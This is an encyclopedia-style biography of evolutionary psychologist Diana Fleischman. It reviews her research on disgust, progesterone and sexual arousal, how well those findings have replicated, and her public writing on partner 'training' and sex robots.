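# Diana Fleischman: evolutionary psychologist and public writer

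## Education, academic posts and the move to public writing

Diana Santos Fleischman (born 22 April 1981) is an American evolutionary psychologist, essayist and podcast host. She studies disgust, hormones and sexuality. She earned her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2009, taught at the University of Portsmouth in England from 2011 to 2020, and now holds a research post at the University of New Mexico. She also writes and speaks for the public about morality, animals, relationships and heredity. Much of her public audience comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which ways of helping others do the most good, and from the rationalist community, a network of blogs and meetups concerned with better reasoning.

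Evolutionary psychology studies emotions, perceptions and habits of thought as products of natural and sexual selection, which biologists routinely use to explain bodies. Natural selection favours inherited traits that help a creature survive and reproduce, and sexual selection favours those that help it attract mates or choose good ones. A researcher typically starts with a problem that people's ancestors faced repeatedly, such as infection, predicts how a mind suited to that problem would respond, and tests whether living people respond that way. One such prediction is that people recoil from rotting meat, and recoil harder when their bodies' defences are low.

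Evolutionary psychology has many opponents. In the summary of a public lecture, Fleischman (2019), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, listed their main criticisms, which are that the field is biologically determinist, reactionary, and insufficiently falsifiable and rigorous. Critics question its falsifiability because nobody can observe the ancestral environment, so an ingenious researcher can think up a function for almost any behaviour after the fact. This objection is weaker against a hypothesis that predicts something nobody had yet looked for.

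### From Georgia to New Mexico

Fleischman was born in São Paulo, Brazil, and grew up in Georgia, in a part of the United States that she remembered as Christian and creationist. The fullest account of her early life is an interview she gave to Sarah Radtke in Portsmouth on 9 November 2011 for the oral history project Psychology's Feminist Voices. It was published as Radtke (2013), *Interview with Diana S. Fleischman*.

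Fleischman said that as a small child she carried a book about evolution around like a teddy bear. When a middle-school teacher asked the class to bring in science articles, she brought one about Java Man, a fossil of an early human relative. The teacher told the class that evolution was just a theory and that nobody had to believe it. Fleischman argued with her in front of everyone, then with the other pupils, and got the nickname "Monkey Girl", which stuck into high school. She later told the story in her application essay for graduate school, where David Buss and others remembered her by it.

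Fleischman went to Oglethorpe University in Atlanta expecting to become a therapist, the only career in psychology she knew of. The only person there with an interest in evolutionary psychology had died the year before she arrived. She once asked a professor whether the personality course would cover the textbook's chapter on the subject. The professor replied that evolutionary psychologists were idiots who thought men liked high heels because they made women easier to knock over. Fleischman took her first course in evolutionary psychology at the London School of Economics, during an undergraduate year in London. The field combined her childhood love of biology with her teenage interest in psychology, and she made it her profession.

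After an internship at a chimpanzee research facility, she began her doctorate at Texas under Buss, one of the founders of the field. She studied how hormones influence disgust sensitivity, meaning how strongly a person reacts to repellent things. This was quite different from Buss's own interests, which she summed up as murder, violence and the darker side of sexual behaviour. She told Radtke that most supervisors want a student to produce a spin-off of the supervisor's earlier work. Buss let her choose her own projects and collaborators.

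Fleischman's most important collaborator was Daniel Fessler, an anthropologist she met at the 2004 Human Behavior and Evolution Society conference. They never worked at the same university, but she named him and Buss as her main mentors and said Fessler's way of thinking was closer to hers. The two mentors could disagree sharply about her work. She and Fessler ran an experiment on whether priming, or exposing people to a cue before measuring their responses, could change their motivation towards same-sex behaviour. When she showed the first results to the Texas lab, Buss had few objections to the design but did not believe that priming could have such an effect.

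She also helped defend evolutionary psychology. Confer, Easton and colleagues (2010) surveyed the field's controversies and limitations in *American Psychologist*. Fleischman was one of the seven authors, who were all at Texas and included Buss. She records in *Publications* that all seven contributed equally.

Fleischman then held two postdoctoral posts, which she described as a tour of the practical uses of her research. At the University of North Carolina's Center for Women's Mood Disorders, she worked on premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe disturbance of mood in the days before menstruation. She had once thought the condition was socially constructed, partly because of a study in which Spanish and American women reported different premenstrual cravings. The centre's method helped change her mind. Women rated their moods daily over many cycles, and someone else matched the ratings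 to the cycle. The pattern stayed hidden until the study ended, but the premenstrual days still stood out. She remained puzzled by the cause, because nobody had shown that women with the disorder have larger hormonal swings than other women.

In the other post, she applied her knowledge of disgust to getting people to wash their hands. This work led to a 2011 paper in *BMJ Open* that used sensors to track hand washing with soap in Britain as the media reported on the H1N1 influenza pandemic. Fleischman did not name the host institution in the oral history, her lecture biography or her list of publications, so where she held the post remains uncertain.

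Fleischman joined the University of Portsmouth as a lecturer in 2011 and regained the independence she had missed as a postdoc. She began with a dozen first- and second-year students to tutor, and was a senior lecturer by 2019. ProSocial World, which has published her work, called her both a senior lecturer and an associate professor in the same profile. She belonged to the university's Centre for Comparative and Evolutionary Psychology, researched disgust and taught a course on the psychology of human sexuality.

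She left in 2020 and later moved to New Mexico. Biographies differ on her position there, and some give it as associate research professor. The University of New Mexico's *All Faculty* page, a better source for the university's own titles, lists her as a research assistant professor in the psychology department, in the area of evolution and development. At American universities, "research" in such a title usually means the post is outside the tenure track.

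### Feminism and the charge of excusing

Fleischman traced her feminism to an aunt, a former literature professor, who read her feminist fairy tales and gave her a diamond ring in return for a promise not to marry before she was twenty-seven. Fleischman said no one else in the family cared that she went to graduate school. In 2011 she called herself a "core feminist", because she thought women should have the same opportunities as men, and a "difference feminist", because she thought the sexes had distinct skills, motivations and goals. She added that the individual's wants and needs are what count in the end.

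Fleischman used evolutionary psychology to argue that ancestral women had faced recurrent problems that ancestral men had not, and that these problems should have shaped women's minds in ways psychologists had barely explored. She meant friendship and avoiding disease as much as mating. She also told Radtke that surveys find women more family-oriented than men, and that most women want a partner and a family or want to live close to their relatives. She argued that institutions should adapt, starting with flexible working, and that reformers who insist women are no different from men in this respect undermine their own case.

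That argument depends less on evolution than she suggested. Flexible work is a good idea if many women want it, whether because of natural selection or upbringing, and a survey of what women want cannot show which is the cause. The cause matters more for predicting whether they would still want it if girls grew up differently. On this point, Fleischman drew a comparison with sexual orientation. Feminists usually hold that people are born gay and that therapy cannot change them. But if socialisation is strong enough to give little girls their taste for pink and dolls, she argued, then parents who desperately want a heterosexual child should be able to raise one, and there would be no gay people. This is a fair objection to the view that upbringing can do anything. A more moderate critic can reply that some traits are easier to influence than others, and that a liking for pink may be easier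 to influence than sexual orientation.

Fleischman also applied the point about shared biology to other species. She saw women as one kind of female mammal, so she thought feminists had reason to object when dairy farmers take calves from their mothers.

Radtke also asked about the inflammatory hypothesis that some men have an evolved disposition to rape under certain conditions. Fleischman addressed the outrage it provokes but did not defend the hypothesis itself. She said nobody minds hearing that male lions have an adaptation for killing cubs when they take over a new group of females, but people would mind very much if she said women had an adaptation for infanticide. She attributed the difference to a wish to keep humans separate from other animals, the mistaken belief that whatever is biological is fixed, and the naturalistic fallacy, the inference that a thing is good because it is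 natural.

There were counterexamples in her own life. She believed that humans had evolved to eat meat, but she was a vegan who thought it wrong to make animals suffer. The death of a stranger in Africa for lack of clean water did not affect her evolutionary fitness, but she still gave money to charities that provide it.

Her reply answers the charge, because explaining a behaviour doesn't mean approving of it. But a critic could accept the reply and still think the evidence for a particular adaptation is poor, or expect the public to take the explanation as an excuse, whatever the scientist meant. Fleischman partly conceded this, saying that she could understand criticism of the science behind the rape hypothesis, and that evolutionary psychologists can be sensationalistic and draw attention to themselves.

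Fleischman said she used to get upset when people called evolutionary psychology trash, but by then she thought it was far more important for people to be kind to one another and stop eating meat than to believe in her discipline.

### Lectures, podcasts and a newsletter

Fleischman began her public work before she had properly settled at Portsmouth. She ended the interview with Radtke by advertising *The Vegan Option*, a blog and podcast she had just helped to start. Two years later she argued that vegans could eat oysters and mussels, which brought her what Prospect's *Psychologist Diana Fleischman on how to train your boyfriend* (2023) called her first online notoriety.

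On 8 February 2018 she gave the annual Darwin Day lecture in London for Humanists UK, an organisation for non-religious people, on the evolution of human morality. In an essay for ProSocial World that May, she argued that people's evolved moral feelings get in the way of a universal morality and make them averse to changes in human nature that would bring those feelings into line with the well-being of all sentient creatures. This went well beyond her 2011 answer to Radtke that what is natural need not be good, because she was now treating part of evolved human nature as an obstacle to doing good. The people behind the website Sentientism say in *Diana Fleischman* that the lecture helped inspire their campaign. Sentientism is the view that every being able to suffer or feel pleasure deserves moral concern, and Fleischman's handle on Twitter, now X, is @sentientist.

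Her 2019 introductory lecture on evolutionary psychology, which lasted an hour and three quarters, was released as a podcast. She was also a guest of the British comedian Adam Buxton, and the notes to his *EP.112* link to another of her recorded talks, on the role of disgust in human life. In August 2020 she began a *Psychology Today* blog called "How to Train Your Boyfriend", also the title of a book she was planning.

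Effective altruism suited Fleischman's existing views. Its followers use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. In practice, they ask how much suffering a given amount of money or work could prevent, and try to act on the answer even when that means helping distant strangers or other species. In 2011, Fleischman had described her case for veganism as basic utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness and suffering they produce. While at Portsmouth, she sat on the board of the Sentience Institute, a think tank that encourages people to extend their moral concern to nonhuman animals.

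The rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism but started from an interest in reasoning better. It grew up around the online forum LessWrong, related blogs and local meetups. Its members want to catch their own biases, hold beliefs only as firmly as the evidence allows, and discuss awkward conclusions calmly. Fleischman gave a joint interview at the community's New York meetup with Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico. In the published version, *Interview with Diana Fleischman and Geoffrey Miller*, the host introduced them both as effective altruists, and they discussed sex, morality, children and jealousy. Fleischman liked to treat such subjects as scientific questions, and she could expect a friendlier hearing there than her professor at Oglethorpe had given her.

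In July 2023 Prospect introduced her as a psychologist, essayist and podcaster. She had recently begun hosting the podcast of Aporia, an online magazine that advertises its defiance of political correctness and that critics have linked to the far right. She debated surrogacy there with the writer Louise Perry and interviewed the economist Bryan Caplan about his book *Don't Be a Feminist*. Caplan thought it was the best interview he had given on the topic. She has also been a guest on other programmes, including that of the writer Razib Khan, who asked her about the origins and methods of evolutionary psychology and then about her essay on eugenics.

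She also has a newsletter on the publishing platform Substack. An undated Reletter directory entry, *sentient opinions*, gives the newsletter's name as "Dissentient" and lists three issues. Jeff Kaufman used the same name in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 October 2024. Podchaser calls her website "Dianaverse", a name that sometimes appears beside her own.

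## Research on disgust, hormones and sexual behaviour

Most of Fleischman's laboratory research started from the idea that disgust keeps people away from infection, and so should be stronger when an infection would do more harm. Her doctoral thesis, *Women's psychology of disease avoidance*, contained three studies. Two were about the menstrual cycle and progesterone, a hormone that rises after ovulation and in pregnancy and alters immune responses. The third was about how disgust and sexual arousal affect each other.

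Disease threatens both sexes, but women tend to be more easily disgusted than men and more often have obsessive-compulsive disorder, as Fleischman pointed out in *Women's disgust adaptations* (2014). These differences gave her a reason to concentrate on women, and pregnancy was an obvious place to look for an explanation.

### The compensatory prophylaxis hypothesis

Fessler proposed this hypothesis in 2001 and developed it with David Navarrete in 2003. It starts with the rise in progesterone after ovulation, which prepares the body for pregnancy. An embryo carries the father's genes as well as the mother's, so her immune system could attack it as foreign. Progesterone reduces some inflammatory responses and makes an attack less likely. This happens in every cycle, whether or not an egg has been fertilised, because there is no chemical sign of an embryo until it begins to release a hormone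 of its own.

The damping leaves the woman more open to infection. If she is also more easily disgusted in those weeks, she will touch and eat fewer contaminated things, which will make up for some of the lost protection. Permanently strong disgust would be wasteful, since it also puts people off safe food and useful company. The hypothesis therefore predicts that disgust rises after ovulation, falls again if no pregnancy follows, and is strong in early pregnancy.

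In their first test, with 307 women, Fessler and Navarrete did not find the predicted pattern in general disgust sensitivity. A 2005 study by Fessler and others gave the prediction more support, as women in the first trimester of pregnancy reported more disgust than women in later trimesters. In the first study of her thesis, Fleischman found more disgust and more obsessive-compulsive symptoms at times of the menstrual cycle when progesterone should be high, but she estimated hormone levels from the calendar instead of measuring them.

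Fleischman and Fessler (2011), in *Progesterone's effects on the psychology of disease avoidance*, measured progesterone in saliva from women with natural cycles instead of estimating it. The women rated pictures containing cues of disease and answered questions about contamination, such as whether their hands had felt dirty in the last 24 hours after touching money. Women with more progesterone reported more disgust and more worry about contamination. The abstract gives a sample of 120 women, but later researchers give 79, which is probably the number whose progesterone was included in the analysis.

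### Differences between women and changes within a woman

The 2011 study compared women with one another, but the hypothesis is about how each woman changes over her cycle. In an invented example of why this matters, three women give saliva and rate their disgust from 1 to 7, once before ovulation and once after.

| Woman | Progesterone before | Progesterone after | Disgust before | Disgust after |
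|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Beth | 30 | 150 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 40 | 200 | 5 | 5 |

On either day, the woman with the most progesterone is also the most disgusted, and the correlation across the women is perfect. Yet each woman's disgust stays the same when her progesterone rises fivefold. Something else about Carla, such as her age or general anxiety, might raise both. A researcher who tested each woman once would see the correlation and could easily mistake it for an effect of the cycle. A researcher could also miss a real effect of the cycle, because large differences between women can hide a small change that all of them share.

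In 2016, Agnieszka Żelaźniewicz and colleagues tested 30 women during menstruation and again about a week after ovulation. The women's disgust at cues of disease did not change between the sessions, but in the second session, those with more progesterone were more disgusted.

Jones, Hahn and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test in *Hormonal correlates of pathogen disgust*, recruiting 375 women who were not using hormonal contraception. The women were tested in blocks of five weekly sessions. Most completed at least five sessions and 98 completed ten. At each session, they gave saliva and rated how disgusting they found things like stepping in dog mess. The researchers compared each woman's hormone levels with her own average, which removes stable differences between women. Disgust ratings did not rise or fall with progesterone, oestradiol, testosterone or cortisol.

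Fleischman and Fessler replied in the same journal that year. They offered three explanations: the hypothesis might be wrong, the measures might differ in what they could detect, or something other than progesterone might control disgust. They allowed that the hypothesis might be wrong because immune changes over the cycle were too small or too inconsistent for a behavioural response to have evolved. They also accepted that the new study's statistical power favoured this explanation over a measurement problem. Jones, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Fleischman and Fessler's (2018) comment*, agreed that better measures of disgust and immune strength might yet reveal evidence for the hypothesis.

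Some of the 2011 questions asked about the last 24 hours, whereas Jones and colleagues had asked women how disgusting they found things in general. In *Hormones, ovulatory cycle phase and pathogen disgust*, Stern and Shiramizu (2022) asked women to answer for that day or the last 24 hours, and used the same contamination questions as Fleischman and Fessler. They tested 257 women four times each, measured hormones in saliva and confirmed ovulation with urine tests. They found no link between the women's answers and progesterone or cycle phase, either within women or between them.

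They scaled progesterone so that one unit covered most of a woman's usual range. The estimated effect of one unit was a rise of 0.1 points on the seven-point disgust scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.27. They could therefore have missed a rise of a quarter of a point, but the data make a large rise implausible.

Bressan and Kramer (2021), in *Progesterone does raise disgust*, objected to the repeated use of one questionnaire. Women who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, which would hide a real change in disgust. The objection is reasonable for comparisons within women, but Jones and colleagues also analysed the first session alone, when the women had no earlier answers to remember, and did not find the correlation across women reported in 2011 there either.

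### Later evidence in favour

Karolina Miłkowska and colleagues did find the predicted pattern in 2021, when they tested 93 women in both halves of the cycle, confirmed ovulation with urine tests and found more disgust at cues of disease after ovulation. Stern and Shiramizu noted that every woman in that study had her first session in the fertile phase, so the order of testing might have affected the result. In their own data, though, women reported slightly less disgust in later sessions, which would have made the increase Miłkowska found smaller, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

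Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Opposite effects of estradiol and progesterone on woman's disgust processing*, suspected that self-reports were the problem. They used a reaction-time task that measures how readily people pair disgusting phrases with bad words. Among 88 Chinese students, the 30 tested after ovulation paired them most readily. When the students rated how disgusting the phrases were, their ratings did not differ overall between cycle phases. A further analysis found a difference for the milder phrases, but the highest ratings came from menstruating women, whose progesterone is low, which fits poorly with an explanation based on progesterone. The study also tested a different group of women in each phase.

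Pregnancy should be a better test, since the hormonal changes are much larger. Dlouhá, Roberts and colleagues followed 94 women through all three trimesters and for some weeks after birth (*Longitudinal changes in disgust sensitivity during pregnancy and the early postpartum period*, 2023). The women's overall disgust scores were lowest in the first trimester and highest after birth, when progesterone has fallen. An earlier longitudinal study had found the strongest disgust in the first trimester.

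Dlouhá and colleagues did find one result that the hypothesis predicts. In the first trimester, 22 women who had recently had an infection averaged 29.1 out of 48 on a scale of disgust at food, animals and bodily products, against 25.1 for the other 70. The difference did not appear in later trimesters. They also noted that immunologists no longer see early pregnancy as a time of general immune suppression. Some defences weaken while others strengthen, so the extra risk of infection that disgust is supposed to offset is less certain than it looked in 2005.

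Kaňková, Dlouhá and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Disgust Sensitivity during Pregnancy and Endogenous Steroids*, measured a wide range of steroid hormones in the blood of 179 women in the first and third trimesters of pregnancy. Women with higher levels of testosterone and related hormones tended to report more disgust. Progesterone did not significantly predict disgust in either trimester. Some of its breakdown products did, but whether they were linked to more or less disgust depended on the trimester and the type of disgust. In the first trimester, the best combination of hormones accounted for about a sixth of the variation in disgust at cues of disease. Because the analysis included so many hormones, any one of these links could be due to chance, and the findings need replication.

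### The mouse experiment

Researchers cannot readily give women hormones to see whether they become more disgusted, but they can do this with mice. Martin Kavaliers and colleagues divided female mice into five groups, which received a low dose of progesterone, a high dose of progesterone, a hormone that the body makes from progesterone, an injection of diluted peanut oil, or nothing. Each mouse could then investigate the smells of a healthy male and an infected one. The researchers found no significant difference among the five groups and concluded that the experiment gave the hypothesis minimal support.

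Bressan and Kramer asked Kavaliers for the data, pooled the three hormone groups, and compared them with the two control groups, also pooled. The treated mice spent significantly less time near the infected male's smell, by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. This is compatible with the first result, because a test of one specific difference in 50 mice is stronger than a test for any difference among five small groups. Bressan and Kramer's comparison is also the more natural one for the hypothesis. But they chose it after the first analysis had found no significant difference, so a new experiment with the comparison fixed in advance would be more convincing.

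Kavaliers's group has since moved somewhat closer to their position. In *Social factors and the neurobiology of pathogen avoidance*, Kavaliers, Ossenkopp and colleagues (2022) listed progesterone among the substances involved when rodents recognise and avoid infection, but said it was not yet known where in the brain it acts. It is also unclear how much a preference for one smell matters outside the cage. In *Neurobiology of Pathogen Avoidance and Mate Choice*, Cantini, Choleris and Kavaliers (2024) described an experiment in a semi-natural setting in which female rats mated no differently with the males they had sniffed most.

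As of 2026, the claim that progesterone makes women noticeably more disgusted after ovulation looks doubtful. Neither of the two largest studies that measured hormones found this effect, and the design of Fleischman's 2011 study could not establish it. A smaller effect, or one limited to women who are ill or pregnant, is still possible. Stern and Shiramizu could conclude little about illness, because women reported feeling sick in only 55 of 1,028 sessions. Fessler has continued to study pregnancy and co-wrote a 2025 paper on how aversions to smells and foods relate to nausea and immune changes in early pregnancy.

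### Hand washing

Nearly all the research on women relies on what they say disgusts them, but Fleischman's hand-washing study measured behaviour. People tend to exaggerate how often they wash their hands when asked, and sensors avoid this by recording soap use directly. Rates of washing changed in response to media coverage of the H1N1 pandemic.

The measure was better than a questionnaire, but the cause of the handwashing is harder to identify. News coverage grew while the virus was spreading, official advice was circulating and people were hearing about sick friends. Any of these could have led people to wash their hands. So could fear, which is a different emotion from disgust even if it has the same effect on handwashing.

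### Disgust and sexual arousal

Sex involves contact with another person's saliva, sweat and other fluids, which can carry disease and which people find disgusting in most settings. People who never overcame that disgust would have few children, but feeling none would lead to more infections. Fleischman wanted to know whether disgust lowers sexual arousal, arousal lowers disgust, or both.

She tested this with Lisa Dawn Hamilton, Fessler and Cindy Meston in an experiment published in *PLoS ONE* in 2015. According to the abstract on *Papers by Diana Fleischman*, the final sample was 76 women in four conditions. In two conditions, the women rated disgusting images either before or after watching a pornographic clip. The other two conditions used frightening images instead. Fear is also unpleasant, so this comparison could show whether any effect was specific to disgust. The women reported their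 disgust and fear, and the researchers measured genital arousal with a vaginal photoplethysmograph, a small probe that uses light to detect changes in blood flow.

Women who had rated disgusting images first were less aroused by the clip than women in the comparison conditions, including those who had rated frightening images. The review *Disgust and Sex* cites a second experiment from 2015, by Andrews and colleagues, with the same basic result.

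The evidence for the reverse effect, of sexual arousal on disgust, was weaker. In 2011, while the work was still in progress, Fleischman told Radtke that arousal seemed to make women more easily disgusted, the opposite of what one study had found in men. In the published results, arousal went with stronger disgust in women who were easily disgusted to begin with and with weaker disgust in those who were not.

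The 76 women were split among four conditions, with about 19 in each. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. A smaller true difference will usually reach significance only when chance has exaggerated it. The evidence that disgust lowers arousal is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it does so, and a second experiment supports the finding. The finding that depends on a woman's general disgust sensitivity is much less certain, because it relies on differences among the few women within a condition. Blood flow is only one part of arousal and can differ from what a woman says she feels or wants.

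The follow-up, *Disgust Trumps Lust* (2017), by Florian Zsok, Fleischman, Charmaine Borg and Edward Morrison, used photographs of men's faces in an online experiment. The faces varied in attractiveness, and some had blemishes as a sign of disease. Women rated how disgusted they would be by various kinds of contact with each man, once when sexually aroused and once when not. The researchers expected arousal to reduce disgust towards attractive, healthy men but not towards the others. Attractiveness and blemishes affected the ratings, but arousal did not.

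Taken with the 2015 experiment, this suggests that disgust can dampen women's arousal more easily than arousal can dampen their disgust. But the women, alone at a computer, may simply not have become aroused enough to show an effect. Imagining contact with a stranger in a photograph may also be a poor guide to how people feel with a partner they have chosen. As of 2026, the effect of disgust on arousal is the best supported of Fleischman's experimental findings, and it is unclear whether arousal lowers women's disgust.

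### Ovulation and risk

Fleischman also looked for changes in behaviour around ovulation, when sex with the wrong man could have done the most harm to an ancestral woman's reproductive success. In 2011 she was trying to publish a paper reporting that women near ovulation did more to find partners but took fewer risks, such as walking around at night. The underlying hypothesis, which she called very contentious, was that women near ovulation avoid situations where they might be raped.

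In a related project, Fleischman, Buss and Carin Perilloux studied what they called "resource friends", male friends who gave a woman gifts or meals but were not her partner or relative. The women had very little interest in sex with these men, but most of the men were interested in them. A woman whose friend made many advances was less likely to spend time with him when she was ovulating.

These ideas face the same difficulty as the work on progesterone. Stern and Shiramizu cite a calculation that a study that compares different women and estimates ovulation by counting days needs 1,213 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, while 48 are enough if the same women are tested repeatedly and urine tests are used to detect ovulation. Much of the older research on the menstrual cycle used far fewer than 1,213 participants, and psychologists have become warier of its conclusions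 since 2011.

### Same-sex motivation and friendship

Progesterone also appears in Fleischman's work on why people who are not exclusively gay sometimes want sexual contact with their own sex. She noted that such people account for most same-sex behaviour, so a theory of exclusive homosexuality alone would leave most of it unexplained. She suggested that sex, because it is so rewarding, could also have come to help people strengthen alliances. This idea, the affiliation hypothesis, predicts that wanting social bonds will increase the motivation for same-sex contact.

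Fleischman could test the idea using progesterone, which other researchers had linked to the wish for closeness with others. She had seen a hint of this link in her work on premenstrual dysphoric disorder. Among women who were especially sensitive to rejection, those without the disorder had higher progesterone than those with it. She thought the hormone might help such women by encouraging them to seek company.

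Fleischman, Fessler and Cholakians published their tests in *Archives of Sexual Behavior* in 2015. They developed a questionnaire on same-sex motivation with 244 men and women. They then measured progesterone in 92 women and found that women with higher levels scored higher on the questionnaire. In the last study, 59 men saw material meant to bring to mind friendship, sex or something neutral. The men primed with friendship were more willing to consider same-sex contact than the others, and the effect was stronger in men with high progesterone.

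The result for women is another correlation between different people, and could arise in the same way as the one in the invented example. The experiment with men is stronger in principle, because the researchers controlled what the men saw. But it had only about 20 men in each condition, and the progesterone analysis divided them further. In 2011, Fleischman had told Radtke that there was no clear relationship between progesterone and same-sex motivation in men. Buss's early doubt that priming could have such an effect also seems more justified now, since many priming effects from those years failed to replicate in larger samples.

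Even a secure result would leave much of the evolutionary claim untested. People may enjoy sexual contact with friends simply because sex is enjoyable, without natural selection having favoured it as a way to form alliances. To show that selection did favour it, researchers would need evidence that such contact makes alliances stronger or longer-lasting, and that those alliances helped people survive or raise children. As of 2026, the affiliation hypothesis is plausible, and two small studies support it.

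## Writing on relationships, sex robots and AI companions

Fleischman's popular writing on relationships is about what one partner can change in the other, whereas her laboratory work was about sexual behaviour that natural selection might have shaped. "How to Train Your Boyfriend", her blog and planned book, combines evolutionary psychology with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains the behaviour of people and animals by its past consequences.

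### Training a partner

Behaviourists call any consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent a reward, and any consequence that makes it less frequent a punishment. If a woman scolds her boyfriend for looking at his phone during dinner, and he does it more often because it is the only time she gives him any attention, her scolding is a reward even if she meant it as a punishment.

In her interview with Prospect, Fleischman gave a sharp word and the withdrawal of attention as examples of punishment. Her examples of rewards were eye contact, affection, food, sex, and turning the conversation to something that makes the other person feel good about themselves. She said punishment is easier, but rewards do more for a lasting and happy relationship. According to behaviourism, people punish anyway because a sharp word often stops the annoying behaviour at once, which rewards the person who said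 it, and the resentment comes later.

She thinks the advice is especially useful for women, because they tend to be more interested in changing men's behaviour than men are in changing women's. The techniques should work equally well whichever sex uses them.

The obvious worry is that this is manipulation. Fleischman replies that partners shape each other's behaviour all the time, so they might as well think about how to do it wisely. She is right that influence is unavoidable, but planned influence can still be worse than unplanned. A smile normally shows that someone is pleased. If a man discovers that his girlfriend has been smiling to get him to take the bins out, he has some reason to doubt her other smiles, and they will probably stop working as rewards.

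Being open about the training removes much of the problem. Fleischman said that her husband, Geoffrey Miller, knew what she was doing. When she lost her temper, he would tell her that this was bad training and that he wouldn't do what she wanted. A man who can recognise the technique and refuse can still choose. It also matters which technique she uses. Few people would mind praise for something they were happy to do, but withholding affection until a partner gives in coerces him. That couples do this without reading a book doesn't justify it. Her reply is therefore more convincing for rewards than for punishments.

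Prospect called the book forthcoming in July 2023. As of December 2026, no published edition seems to exist.

### The case in "Uncanny Vulvas"

Fleischman's argument about sex robots, humanlike machines for sexual use that can move or respond to some degree, starts from the burdens of courtship. Courtship takes time and money and involves some humiliation for both sides. She wrote about sex robots in "Uncanny Vulvas", an essay for *Jacobite* magazine, and much of her conversation with the philosopher John Danaher on his podcast was based on it. The show notes to Danaher's *Episode #44* list three arguments and a number of objections, but not her replies.

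The arguments rest on an investment theory of sex. A female mammal typically has to carry and then nurse her offspring, while a male can sometimes invest very little. A bad choice of mate therefore hurts her more, so natural selection should have made females choosier. A male can have more offspring by mating with more females, so selection should have made males more interested in variety and more willing to have casual sex. If so, men will do more of the pursuing. But human fathers often invest a great deal too, which should make men choosy about long-term partners and narrow the difference between the sexes.

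Danaher asked how good the evidence was for humans, and the notes link to an article by the psychologist David Schmitt about who would agree to sex with a stranger. In the classic experiment, Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield had students approach strangers of the opposite sex on an American campus and invite them to bed. About seven in ten men and no women said yes. Danaher also questioned whether such studies resemble ordinary life. A woman may turn down a strange man because he could be dangerous, so her refusal is a poor measure of how much she wants casual sex.

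Evolutionary psychologists still defend the premise that men on average want more sexual variety and more partners than women do, as Stewart-Williams (2026) did in *We Can't Just Lie About Sex Differences*. Saxbe (2026), in *How fake evolutionary psychology is ruining your relationships*, criticized a popular exaggeration that is easier to attack than the theory itself. She had heard her teenage son and his friend agree that women always flock to the richest, tallest and most attractive man. She recommended a book by the psychologist Paul Eastwick, who disputes that people have an objective "mate value".

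Eastwick's point affects the argument about robots, because how much effort courtship takes depends on how much people agree about who is desirable. If all women rank men in the same order, the men at the bottom have poor prospects however hard they try, and a robot may look like a good alternative. But if women's tastes vary widely, many of these men would do better to meet more women.

Fleischman's first argument was that men will turn to sex robots because courtship is becoming more demanding. For this to follow from the sex difference, courtship must in fact be getting more demanding, and a robot must supply enough of what men want from it. A man looking for love, children or the admiration of his friends will get little of this from a robot. One objection in the notes, "Not all men", seems right. The prediction is more believable for men who mainly want sex and have trouble finding it.

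Danaher also asked whether something similar could be true of women, and whether courtship might be much more burdensome for them than for men. Women risk pregnancy and are in more danger from a violent date, which ought to give them a strong reason to prefer machines as well. A defender of the theory can answer that women are less interested in casual sex, so a machine that provides only sex replaces less of what they want. This answer would not apply to a machine that provided affection.

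### Robots for dangerous men

The second argument was that sex robots could be a treatment for dangerous men. This depends on sexual desire working somewhat like hunger, so that a man who has satisfied it with a machine will be less likely to attack a person.

Danaher's main objection was that a robot might embolden such a man instead of satiating him. Behaviourism, which interests Fleischman, gives this objection some force. If a man acts out a rape on a robot and finds it sexually rewarding, behaviourists would expect him to do it more, but they would not assume that he will do it to a woman. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever only when a light is on soon stops pressing when it is off, and a man might likewise learn to be violent only with the robot. But animals also repeat learned behaviour in similar situations, so a robot that closely resembles a woman might satisfy him more and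 also make him more likely to attack a real one.

Feminists had a similar dispute about pornography. In *The disturbing allure of sex robots*, Bindel (2025) discussed the work of Kathleen Richardson, a prominent opponent of these machines, and recalled the American feminist Robin Morgan's slogan, "Pornography is the theory, rape is the practice." To settle the question for robots, researchers would need to compare offending among similar men with and without access to them, but a trial that might encourage some participants to commit rape would be very hard to justify.

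Another objection was that robots are an ethically poor solution even if they work. They might leave a man's wish to hurt women untouched, and a society that supplied them would be indulging that wish. Therapy that removed it would be better. The notes call Fleischman a utilitarian, and a utilitarian can agree with this and still want robots for men whom therapy doesn't help, because she cares most about how many people get hurt. For her, this objection depends largely on the previous one, since robots have merit as a treatment only if they prevent attacks rather than embolden men to commit them.

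Danaher also asked whether treating dangerous men with robots would stigmatise everyone else who used one. Users of AI companions, conversational systems that people treat as friends or romantic partners, already face some stigma. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, surveyed 1,000 single people about what puts them off a date, and they overwhelmingly disliked the use of an AI companion, according to Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions*. This distaste could easily get worse if people came to associate artificial partners with sex offenders.

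The last objection, called the Futurama argument in the notes, was that if a robot can take away a violent man's motive for violence, it might also take away an ordinary man's motive for working, washing and learning the guitar. The name presumably refers to an episode of the cartoon in which a mock educational film warns that civilisation will collapse if people date robots, because people achieve things to impress the opposite sex. A defender of robots for dangerous men could propose supplying only those men, but Fleischman's first argument was that other men would want robots too.

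### Women and the dating market

Her third argument was that sex robots will also affect women's sexual behaviour. This is plausible, since people adjust to what others will accept, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Suppose a town has 100 single men and 100 single women looking for partners, and 20 of the men give up dating for robots. If those 20 are a cross-section of the men, 100 women are left competing for 80 men, and some may agree to sex sooner or expect less commitment. If the 20 wanted only casual sex, the women who want a relationship lose nobody they would have chosen and spend less time on men who don't want one. The effect on women therefore depends on which men leave, and the investment theory suggests that most of them would be men who wanted casual sex.

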